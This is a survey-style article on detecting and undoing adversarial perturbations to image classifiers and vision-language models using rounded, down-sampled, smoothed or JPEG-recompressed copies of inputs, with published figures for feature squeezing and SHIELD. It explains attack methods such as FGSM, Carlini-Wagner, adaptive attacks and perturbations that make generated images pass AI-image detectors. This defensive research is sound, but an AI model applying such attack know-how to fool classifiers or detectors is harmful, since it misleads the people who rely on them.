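# Checking AI models with reduced-fidelity copies of their inputs

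## How reduced-fidelity copies of an input are made and compared

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. One way to check its answer is to run it again on a cruder copy of the picture, with fewer shades, fewer pixels or less fine detail, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have worked with such reduced-fidelity copies since about 2016, mostly to detect or undo tampering. They started with images and moved on to speech, models that answer questions about pictures, and robot controllers.

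Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, give a small example. They took a photograph of an airplane from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images, and altered its pixels so that a neural network classified it as a ship, with a probability of 0.9037. Then they passed the altered picture through a version of the network that first rounds every pixel to one of a few values. This time the answer was "airplane", at 0.6987. The two predictions disagree, and that alone is a good reason to reject the picture. (Strictly, the example compares two networks, because Khalid and colleagues trained the second one with the rounding step built in.)

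The more common check changes only the input, not the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) use an operation T to make a coarser copy of a picture x. They accept the picture if the classifier C gives both versions the same label, C(x) = C(T(x)), and otherwise treat it as tampered with. The check doesn't require the true label. In their untampered example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "zebra" with 99.97% confidence. The photograph passes because its label stayed the same after they turned it grey, resized it, compressed it or blurred it.

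### Altered inputs and the people who alter them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In symbols, the attacker starts from an input x and a classifier g, and looks for an x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and for which g(x′) = t, where t is a label of the attacker's choosing. A less ambitious attacker settles for g(x′) ≠ g(x). The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one says how to measure distance. Four measures recur:

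- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however large the change.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

If pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, then L0 is 2, L1 is 0.7, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4. The measure used to limit an attack determines which changes are allowed. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, while under an L0 limit, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels.

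A static attacker does not know that a defence is in place and attacks the bare model, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against fairly weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks, and it asks for tests against adaptive attackers. Many of the early results on reduced-fidelity copies come from static attackers, so they show how a check performs against people who do not know about it.

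### Rounding, shrinking and smoothing

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a smaller set of values. A standard greyscale pixel has 8 bits and so 256 possible values. To reduce it to i bits, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rescale its value to between 0 and 1, multiply by 2^i − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2^i − 1. At 3 bits the multiplier is 7, which leaves eight possible values: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1.

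| Pixel | Times 7 | Rounded | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 3.64 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 0.53 | 3.71 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 0.495 | 3.465 | 3 | 0.429 |
| 0.505 | 3.535 | 4 | 0.571 |

If an attacker changes a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53, the reduced-fidelity copy stays the same, because both values round to 0.571. An equal change from 0.495 to 0.505 crosses the boundary between two levels at 0.5, so the pixel's value in the copy changes by about 0.143.

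Rounding can erase a perturbation or make it about fourteen times larger. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) gives the same warning about squeezers in general, the feature-squeezing method's term for operations that make reduced-fidelity copies. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) attributes the difference to the perturbation's size. Rounding can help remove changes to an input image of up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Inside the network, the changes grow from layer to layer, and once they are large enough, rounding at those layers increases them further.

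Rounding can also break up an attacker's pattern without shrinking the average change. Suppose that pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts each one by 0.01. At 3 bits, the rounding boundaries are 1/7 apart, so about 7 pixels in 100 cross one and change by 1/7, or about 0.143. The other 93 round to the same value they would have without the attack. The average change per pixel is still 0.01.

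Handwritten digits are a much easier case than photographs because most of their pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A 1-bit copy makes each pixel black or white depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. Xu and colleagues point out that a change of 0.30 in either direction therefore doesn't affect the copy of a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. I would be wary of applying results on digits to photographs.

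An attacker can also exploit the rounding boundaries. A picture made entirely of 0.49s and 0.51s looks plain grey to a person, but 1-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white image the attacker chooses. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) adds a little random noise before rounding, so that a pixel near a boundary may round either up or down.

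Inputs other than images can also be reduced in fidelity. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rounds the numbers describing a control system's current state, on the reasoning that a true reading and a tampered one can round to the same value if the attacker can change the reading only slightly.

Down-sampling reduces the number of pixels. A 224 × 224 picture reduced to 112 × 112 has a quarter as many, and the scaling algorithm determines which of the original pixels affect the result. Median smoothing removes detail without changing the number of pixels. A small window slides over the picture, and one pixel in it, normally the centre, is replaced by the median of the values in the window. If eight pixels in a 3 × 3 window are near 0.2 and an attacker has set the centre pixel to 1, the median is near 0.2, so smoothing removes the white speck,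 whereas bit-depth reduction would leave it at 1.

Median smoothing and rounding suit different attacks. Xu and colleagues ran four L0 attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and each reduced its accuracy on the attacked pictures to 0%. Median smoothing with a 2 × 2 window brought accuracy back to between 76% and 88%, while rounding to 4 bits never got it above 23%. JPEG compression, which discards more fine detail at lower quality settings, is the other common way to make a copy.

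### From one input to a whole data set

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so many checks make several copies of the input. The original and its copies form the variant set. The same model runs on every member of the set, with any accompanying question unchanged, and a disagreement score measures how much the outputs differ. The crudest score is 0 if all the labels match and 1 otherwise. A finer score compares the full lists of probabilities, and the check flags the input if this score exceeds a chosen threshold.

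Free text is harder to compare. *VALD* (2026) defends vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, by combining the responses to several transformed copies of a picture and giving more weight to elements that are consistent across them. In one failure, the model reported three motorcycles for most copies of a noisy picture of two, and the final caption also had three. Agreement among copies is evidence that an output is stable, but a stable output can still be wrong.

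Running the check on every input in a data set divides the inputs into those whose outputs agree and those whose outputs disagree. If the tester knows which inputs are adversarial, they can calculate the detection rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples whose outputs disagree, and the false positive rate, which is the same share for unaltered inputs. In one test by Liang and colleagues, which used a static attack on handwritten digits, outputs disagreed for 984 of 995 adversarial examples, a detection rate of 98.89%, and for 0.90% of the unaltered digits. When they added the rule C(x) = C(T(x)) to the attacker's search, so that it looked for examples whose outputs agree, the attack succeeded 67.37% of the time.

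The same sorting works when there is no attacker. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) record a vision-language model's answer to a question about a picture and exclude the case if they cannot match the answer to one of the options. They then draw a series of mild alterations, ask the same question about each altered copy, and label the copy by whether the answer changed. One alteration is double JPEG compression, first at a quality between 85 and 95 and then at a different quality between 72 and 85. Others shift the exposure, blur the picture or rotate it slightly. The labels hold for one model only, so the sorting has to be repeated for each new model.

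The benchmark was built by searching for pictures with at least one copy that changed the model's answer and one that did not. A search was abandoned after 15 copies without a change or 50 copies in all. On two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, 11,242 of 27,478 searches (about 41%) found both kinds of copy. Nobody had tampered with these pictures, so a check that makes many copies and requires the same answer from all of them could flag many innocent inputs.

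### The two conditions

Xu and colleagues say that for the comparison to work, a copy of an adversarial example must undo the attack, and a copy of an ordinary input must leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A coarser copy tends to be better at undoing attacks but also tends to change the output more on ordinary inputs.

Liang and colleagues measured the trade-off between catching adversarial examples and avoiding false alarms on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They divided the pixel scale into intervals and gave all the pixels in an interval one value. With two intervals, the check caught 94.35% of the adversarial examples, but only 57.51% of the pictures it flagged were adversarial. With ten intervals, 95.27% of the flagged pictures were adversarial, but the check caught only 66.84% of the adversarial examples. Six intervals gave the best balance between the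 two rates.

Adding a single interval can sharply reduce detection. On handwritten digits, with an attack that shifts pixels by 0.2, the detection rate for adversarial examples was 93.04% with four intervals and 13.26% with five. This is probably because a black pixel that moves from 0 to 0.2 stays within the first interval when intervals are 0.25 wide, but just reaches the next one when they are 0.2 wide. Because no single setting suited both collections, Liang and colleagues chose the number of intervals for each image based on how varied its pixel values were.

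A detector also doesn't have to undo the attack. It can flag an input if the model's outputs for the input and its copy differ, even if both are wrong. In a test on photographs whose pixels an attacker had shifted by 2/255, the same method flagged 860 adversarial examples, and the coarsened copy recovered the original label for 647 of them. The other 213 were correctly flagged, but using the copy's label would not have repaired them.

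### Replacing, flagging and measuring

How much a loss of accuracy on ordinary images matters depends on how the copy is used. Some defences give the model the copy in place of the original. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) does this with images reduced to 3 bits and with JPEG compression, among other transformations. The model then makes only one prediction, so there is nothing to compare it with, and any accuracy lost on ordinary images affects every user, including those who are not under attack.

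Flagging keeps the model's prediction on the original input and uses the copy only as a test. The description of this method has hardly changed in a decade, and *GraphRectify* (2026) still describes it as testing whether predictions stay stable after bit-depth reduction or smoothing. Flagging requires an extra run of the model for each copy and a plan for handling inputs that fail.

Stability tests measure how easily a model's answers change when a picture gets slightly worse, as pictures do when people store, send and resize them. These tests need no attacker and no flag. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models on pictures altered in 49 ways, including down-sampling, pixelation, fewer colour levels and JPEG compression. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the heaviest down-sampling lowered accuracy by 9.73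 percentage points for the InternVL models and 4.92 for the Qwen models.

How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. A mild glass blur, which displaces pixels locally, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, more than many far more visible alterations did, including severe JPEG compression. Checking whether a given copy meets the second condition therefore requires measuring its effect on the model in question.

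*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) similarly reports that the choice of JPEG quality setting can reorder models with close scores on tasks that depend on fine visual detail, even though people can hardly see the difference above a setting of about 70. The paper recommends using a standard quality setting or, preferably, lossless files.

Accuracy can also understate how often answers change, because an alteration sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Jung and colleagues therefore count changed answers. With slight shifts in exposure, they measured change rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of science questions, although both models answered more than 91% of the questions correctly with the original pictures. An exposure shift discards little detail, so the rates for compressed or down-sampled copies could be higher or lower.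 If they were similar, a detector that flagged every changed answer would raise false alarms on roughly a tenth to a fifth of ordinary pictures.

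## JPEG recompression of adversarial images

Like bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression rounds numbers, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns in a picture rather than pixel values. It was designed to discard detail that people hardly notice. Attackers who want to stay unnoticed hide their changes in much the same detail, so several research groups tried using JPEG to remove those changes.

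### How JPEG discards detail

For a colour picture, the encoder usually separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then treats each layer like a greyscale picture. CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the international standard that defines JPEG, describes four main steps:

1. Cut the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Turn the 64 pixel values of each block into 64 other numbers, called coefficients, with a discrete cosine transform.
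3. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round the result to the nearest whole number.
4. Pack the whole numbers into a small file.

One coefficient is proportional to the block's average brightness. Each of the other 63 gives the strength of one wave pattern. Low-frequency patterns shade gradually across the block, and the highest-frequency ones flip between light and dark at nearly every pixel. If f(x, y) is the pixel in column x and row y, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

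F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over all 64 pixels, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other frequency. The transform itself loses nothing, because a decoder can reverse it. The loss comes from the rounding: the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size, which gives a multiple of the step size and not the original coefficient.

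When JPEG compresses a coefficient of 13 with a step size of 10, it divides to get 1.3 and rounds to 1, so the decoder gets back 10. If an attacker adds 1, the coefficient is 14 and the decoder still gets 10, so compression removes the change. If the attacker adds 3, the coefficient is 16, 1.6 rounds to 2, and the decoder gets 20, so compression increases the change from 3 to 10.

The JPEG standard sets no default step sizes. In practice the quality setting controls them, and a lower quality means larger steps. The steps tend to grow with frequency, and in an example table from Stanford University they rise to 31 for the highest frequency. With a step of 31, a coefficient of 4 rounds to 0, and it still rounds to 0 after an attacker adds 10. With a step of 10, the same change moves the decoded value from 0 to 10.

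Most high-frequency coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, well away from the rounding boundary at half a step. Rounding therefore erases small changes to them, much as 1-bit rounding does for the nearly black pixels of a handwritten digit.

A rough calculation shows how large an attack JPEG can remove. JPEG's transform preserves L2 distance, so if an attack changes all 64 pixels of a block by one level on the 0–255 scale, the squared changes in the 64 coefficients also add up to 64. If they spread evenly, each coefficient changes by 1, and an attack of 10 levels changes each one by 10. When a coefficient is near 0 and the quantization step is 10, rounding removes the change of 1 but keeps the change of 10. Real attacks don't spread this evenly, but the calculation suggests that JPEG should work against small attacks and fail against larger ones, provided that the compression comes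 after the attack.

### Small and large attacks on ImageNet

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested this on the ImageNet validation set with OverFeat, an image classifier that others had already trained. They scaled each picture, cropped it to 221 × 221 pixels and attacked it with the Fast Gradient Sign method. This method works out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same amount in the harmful direction:

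Adv(x) = x + (ε/255) · sign(∇J)

Here J is the network's error, measured against the label it gave the original picture, and ∇J is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels. The attack takes a single step of size ε. Dziugaite and colleagues used ε values of 1, 5 and 10, then compressed the attacked pictures at quality 75.

In their example, OverFeat labelled a photograph of a lizard "agama" with a probability of 0.99. After an attack of size 1, it answered "rock crab" at 0.93, and the probability of "agama" fell to 0.00006. Compression brought "agama" back to 0.96. The averages over the whole validation set are less impressive:

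| Attack size | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy after JPEG | Original label's mean probability, attacked | Same, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On unaltered pictures, the accuracy was 58% and the mean probability of the top label was 0.61. Compression therefore recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy lost to the smallest attack, 15 of the 47 lost to the middle one and 8 of the 49 lost to the largest. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the improvement in probability at the two larger sizes as slight. That slightly understates the result at size 5, but they are right that JPEG alone does not solve the problem, since even their largest changes were barely visible.

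The kind of attack matters as well as its size. A month earlier, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, had tested several transformations on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an attack budget of 16/255. They measured the share of adversarial examples that the classifier labelled correctly again after each transformation. For most attacks, changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the pictures. Blur, noise and JPEG worked much better. Against attacks that build up their changes over many small steps, they could restore the correct label for 80% to 90% of the pictures, though no transformation did so for all of them. One-step attacks were the hardest to undo, probably because many-step attacks depend on a more delicate arrangement of pixel values. Dziugaite and colleagues thus tested JPEG against an attack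 that is crude but relatively hard to remove.

### The projection hypothesis and the shuffled noise

To explain why compression might undo an attack, Dziugaite and colleagues start by observing that natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. A random grid almost never looks like a photograph. Training makes a network accurate on natural images but hardly constrains its behavior on other inputs, so they expect adversarial examples to lie outside the set of natural images.

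Nobody knows how to move a picture back to the nearest natural image, but JPEG compression can move, or "project", it onto the larger set of pictures that JPEG can produce. That set contains the natural images the network learned from, because ImageNet consists of JPEG files. If the attacker's change points directly away from the set, the projection removes it and leaves the rest of the picture intact.

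The hypothesis predicts that an attacked picture will do as well as the original once both are compressed. At size 1 the probabilities fell just short of this, and at sizes 5 and 10 they fell far short. A likely reason is that the set of possible JPEG pictures is far larger than the set of natural ones, so compression can produce a picture that is still adversarial.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are so fragile that any disturbance as large as JPEG's would break them. They recorded how much compression changed each value in an attacked picture, shuffled those changes into random positions and added them to the attacked picture. The shuffled changes had the same average, spread and largest value as the real ones and differed only in their arrangement. They lowered accuracy at size 1 from 23% to 7%, whereas real compression had raised it to 48%.

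The control shows that the size of JPEG's changes isn't enough to explain the recovery. It matters which pixels change and in which direction. But the control doesn't show that projection is the right explanation, because shuffling would also destroy the effect if JPEG worked simply by removing high frequencies. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand why compression reverses small attacks.

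### Retraining on compressed pictures

That experiment used only quality 75. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) varied the quality, using images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. It tested the one-step attack and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that gives a picture a different label. As the quality was lowered, the attacks generally succeeded less often, up to a point. Below that quality they succeeded more often again, probably because the compression itself was damaging the pictures enough to cause errors.

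On CIFAR-10, compressing at JPEG quality 100 caused the steepest fall in DeepFool's success, even though it barely rounds the coefficients. Das and colleagues suggest that much of DeepFool's perturbation may be in the colour channels, whose resolution JPEG reduces at any quality.

To let the network cope with heavier compression, they retrained it on compressed pictures, which they call "vaccinating" it. They made nine models, one for each quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10, and started each from the weights of the one before. The model trained at quality 20 was the best on quality-20 pictures and the worst on quality-100 pictures. They then combined the models into an ensemble, in which all nine classified the input at all nine qualities and the label with the most votes out of 81 was chosen.

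| Test pictures | Original model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| Traffic signs, unaltered | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Traffic signs, one-step attack | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

These are large gains with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but compression doesn't account for all of them. The attacker built the pictures against the original model, which is not one of the nine models that vote, so some of the pictures would have failed against a retrained model even without compression. Das and colleagues proposed switching to another combination of compression qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme, which assumes that the attacker would not learn of the new combination.

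### SHIELD and the best amount of compression

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, uses fewer votes. It compresses each 8 × 8 block of the picture at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four models, each retrained at one of those qualities, then classify the resulting patchwork and take a majority vote. The random choice is meant to make the compression harder for an attacker to predict. Against a one-step attack of size 4, SHIELD scored 59.29% with its four votes, almost as high as the 60.13% scored by an ensemble with 64 votes.

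The group's test of plain JPEG is more useful for choosing a quality setting. It covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and used a single model that the group had not retrained. The table gives percentage accuracy for part of the quality range. The Carlini-Wagner attack, like DeepFool, looks for a very small change that is just enough to alter the label. The iterative attack repeats the one-step attack several times.

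| Defence | Unaltered | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative, size 4 | One-step, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG 80 | 74.23 | 73.92 | 73.88 | 57.86 | 46.66 |
| JPEG 60 | 72.97 | 72.46 | 72.52 | 60.74 | 49.33 |
| JPEG 40 | 71.48 | 71.03 | 71.05 | 62.14 | 51.81 |
| JPEG 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
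| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

No single JPEG quality is best against all four attacks. Quality 100 restores nearly all the accuracy lost to Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and heavier compression only lowers accuracy. The one-step and iterative attacks make changes more than twenty times as large by L2 distance, and heavier compression helps against them. Accuracy against the one-step attack is still rising when quality drops to 20, while accuracy against the iterative attack levels off at around quality 30.

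In the DeepFool column, recompression at quality 100 raises accuracy on attacked pictures by about 65 percentage points, so at least that share of all the pictures must have changed label between the original and the copy. A check that compares the two labels would detect nearly all of these attacks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures falls by less than one point, although that figure doesn't count any changes from one wrong label to another.

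All of this holds only for static attackers. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) found in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* that attackers with full knowledge of the defence and a larger budget of 16/255 reduced SHIELD to 17 correct answers out of 1,000. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a classifier behind plain JPEG compression was 65.68% accurate against an attacker unaware of the compression and 8.72% accurate against one who knew everything.

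### JPEG2000

JPEG2000, a later standard, replaces the cosine transform with wavelets and does not need to cut the picture into blocks, so it leaves no visible block edges. It can also make smaller files with less distortion. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel expected it to be the better defence in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018). They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and compressed them as much as their software allowed. Against a one-step attack of size 5, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 47.5% with JPEG and to 63.4% with JPEG2000. Against an iterative attack of size 15, it rose from 1.6% to 22.9% with JPEG and to 51.1% with JPEG2000.

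This comparison isn't quite fair, because the JPEG2000 files were about 5 KB and the JPEG files about 9 to 11.5 KB. Aydemir and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal distortion, using four distortion levels and four attacks. JPEG2000 did better in nine of those 16 comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie. Much of JPEG2000's advantage may be that it can compress further before it ruins the picture. More recent work, such as *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), follows the same logic but uses neural networks to do the compression.

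In their JPEG tests, larger attacks also needed more compression for the best accuracy. They measured distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a lower number means a cruder copy. Accuracy was highest at 28 decibels for an attack of size 5, 25 for size 10 and 23 for size 20.

Aydemir and colleagues conclude that compression works mainly because it removes high frequencies. Their experiment can't establish this, because they applied both compression methods in full and never tested removing the high frequencies alone. They planned to test the transform and rounding separately in later work.

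### Are adversarial changes high-frequency?

The high-frequency explanation is simpler than the projection hypothesis. Attacks put much of their change into fine, rapidly alternating patterns, JPEG rounds those patterns away, and the network receives the original picture again. SHIELD gives the same explanation, arguing that attackers make no effort to keep a picture's mix of frequencies natural.

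In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a strong many-step method and split the resulting changes into frequencies. The changes contained more high-frequency content than natural images do. But when the researchers added waves of one frequency at a time to the pictures, the classifier was sensitive to nearly all of them, except the very lowest. An attacker who can't use high frequencies can use lower ones instead. Yin and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect JPEG to withstand a worst-case attack.

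The data set also matters. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies in an attack most affect a model's output. These were high frequencies for ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10, but frequencies in the lower middle of the range for models trained on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues argue that the early success of blurring and JPEG misled researchers, who saw accuracy recover after high frequencies were removed and took that as proof that the attack had been in those frequencies.

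This doesn't explain why JPEG also recovered a good deal of accuracy on ImageNet. Part of the reason may be that compression scrambles some of the attacker's pattern that it doesn't remove. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studied small changes that people add to pictures to stop image generators from learning from them. Before compression, most of the changes were close to one of two values, one positive and one negative. After JPEG at quality 25, they followed a bell curve, much like random error. Networks tolerate random error far better than a pattern that someone has optimised against them. The shuffled-noise control is compatible with this explanation, because it added noise on top of the attacker's pattern, which was still in the picture.

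Adversarial changes can also be designed to survive JPEG compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) protects photographs of people from use in deepfakes, and it has to work after a social network recompresses them. It places its changes in the low and middle frequencies, where their structure survives compression at qualities 75 and 50. So although JPEG removes high-frequency changes most easily, attackers can put their changes at lower frequencies.

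### Detectors of AI-generated images

Classifiers that name the object in a picture can work without fine detail, but some newer models need it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies three detectors that try to tell generated pictures from photographs. Each one passes the picture through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a compact code and rebuilds it. Generated pictures tend to be rebuilt more accurately than photographs, so a small error suggests a generated picture. The attack adds a faint change to a generated picture to increase this error, and the picture then passes as real.

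Demchenko and colleagues tested the detectors on 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs. They scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random photograph. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks generally lowered the scores to 0.5 or below with budgets of only 3/255 or 4/255.

The researchers then compressed the pictures, as happens when people upload them. JPEG at quality 90 slightly improved the scores under attack, because it disturbed the attacker's changes. As the compression got heavier, its harm to the detectors outweighed this benefit. In the SHIELD experiments, by contrast, accuracy under the one-step attack kept rising as quality fell to 20. The results probably differ because the models rely on different image detail. High-frequency detail has the greatest influence on the rebuilding error,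 so heavy compression destroys the evidence that the detectors here use, and it lowered their scores even when there was no attack. Even after light compression, the attacked pictures generally still passed as real.

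## Feature squeezing: a detector that compares predictions

Feature squeezing uses the copies only to test the model's answer to the original picture, whereas SHIELD and the other JPEG defences replace the original with its copies. Xu and colleagues released the method in 2017 and presented it at a computer security conference in San Diego in February 2018. They observed that digital pictures can vary in far more ways than a classifier needs to tell apart, which gives an attacker many chances to find one that it gets wrong. A squeezer turns many slightly different pictures into the same copy, so the attacker has fewer distinct pictures to choose from.

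### The score

The detector works in five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability of each label.
2. Make one copy of the picture with each squeezer.
3. Run the same classifier on every copy.
4. For each copy, work out how far each label's probability has moved from its original value, ignore the signs and add up the differences.
5. Compare the largest of these sums with a threshold. If it is higher, reject the picture. Otherwise, return the classifier's answer to the original.

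The sum in step 4 is the L1 distance between two lists of probabilities. If g(x) is the list for a picture x, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the squeezers, then

score(x) = max( ‖g(x) − g(s₁(x))‖₁, ‖g(x) − g(s₂(x))‖₁, … )

Here are two made-up pictures, a classifier with three labels and a single squeezer:

| Picture | Probabilities, original | Probabilities, copy | Differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
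| Tampered | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.80, 0 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.08 |

Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.2128 for ImageNet photographs. At that setting, the detector rejects the first picture and accepts the second.

The score runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the probability that moves between labels. In the tampered picture, 80 percentage points move from the second label to the first. With a threshold of 1.2128, the detector rejects a picture if more than about 61 points move.

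Comparing predictions is different from checking whether the label changes. If a classifier gives one label a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, and squeezing swaps the two figures, the label changes but the score is only 0.04. If squeezing lowers the top probability from 0.99 to 0.55, the label stays the same but the score is 0.88.

Xu and colleagues take the largest distance because they assume that different squeezers work against different attacks, and that the one that works will produce the largest distance. But on an ordinary picture, the largest distance comes from whichever squeezer did the most damage, so each added squeezer can increase false alarms.

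### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues scored a set of unaltered pictures and chose a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. This requires no adversarial examples, so the threshold doesn't depend on guessing the attack. They rejected the value with the highest overall accuracy because nearly all inputs to a real system are ordinary, and a detector with many false alarms would be useless.

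They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each collection they tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the best:

| Collection | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
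| ImageNet | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Non-local means smooths a picture by replacing each patch with the average of similar patches from a wider area. Averaging tends to cancel random noise, which differs from patch to patch, but keeps edges that the patches share.

The detection thresholds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of about 400. On MNIST, squeezing moves less than 0.15 percentage points of probability for about 95% of ordinary digits, so even a small shift is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, about 5% of ordinary pictures have a squeezed copy that moves more than 57 points, so an attack has to cause a larger shift than that to be detected.

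Squeezing colour pictures to 1 bit disturbs the classifier so much that the threshold for CIFAR-10 had to be 1.9997, almost the highest possible score, and the detector caught only 1.3% of the successful attacks.

The quality of the classifier matters too. In a shorter paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), the same researchers used 2 × 2 median smoothing alone, with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 78.3% accurate. The detector caught 95.27% of the adversarial examples but also flagged 20.27% of the ordinary pictures. They attribute the false alarms to the classifier, whose predictions were unstable even without an attack. The detection threshold may also have contributed, because they chose it for the highest accuracy on an equal mix of adversarial and ordinary pictures, without limiting false alarms.

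### What the test covered

The attackers in the main test were all static. For each attack, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 pictures in the collection that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered them. They used seven methods:

- the one-step Fast Gradient Sign method (FGSM), the iterative attack and DeepFool, which accept any wrong label
- the three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which keep the L0, L2 or L-infinity distance small
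- the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to the few pixels that do most to raise the probability of a chosen label.

They ran each of the last four methods twice, once targeting the next label on the list and once targeting the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. This made eleven attacks in all, but they used the full set only on CIFAR-10. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed more memory than the test machine had.

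Xu and colleagues then added an equal number of unaltered pictures to the adversarial ones and split the set at random, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to measure the results. The detection rate for a single attack is therefore based on about 50 pictures at most, so small differences between attacks mean little. The false positive rate on ImageNet is based on roughly 450 photographs. It exceeded the 5% target because the threshold chosen on one half of the photographs was too low for the other.

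A false positive rate of 8.33% also means that most alarms are false when adversarial images are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 photographs were adversarial, a detector with the ImageNet rates would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 832 of the ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

The detector also flagged between 20% and 25% of the failed attacks, in which the altered picture did not fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an attacker who needs many attempts may be noticed before one works.

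### Which squeezer catches which attack

On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack aimed at the next label changed 85% of the pixels by up to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L0 version changed 0.3% of the pixels by up to about 0.9.

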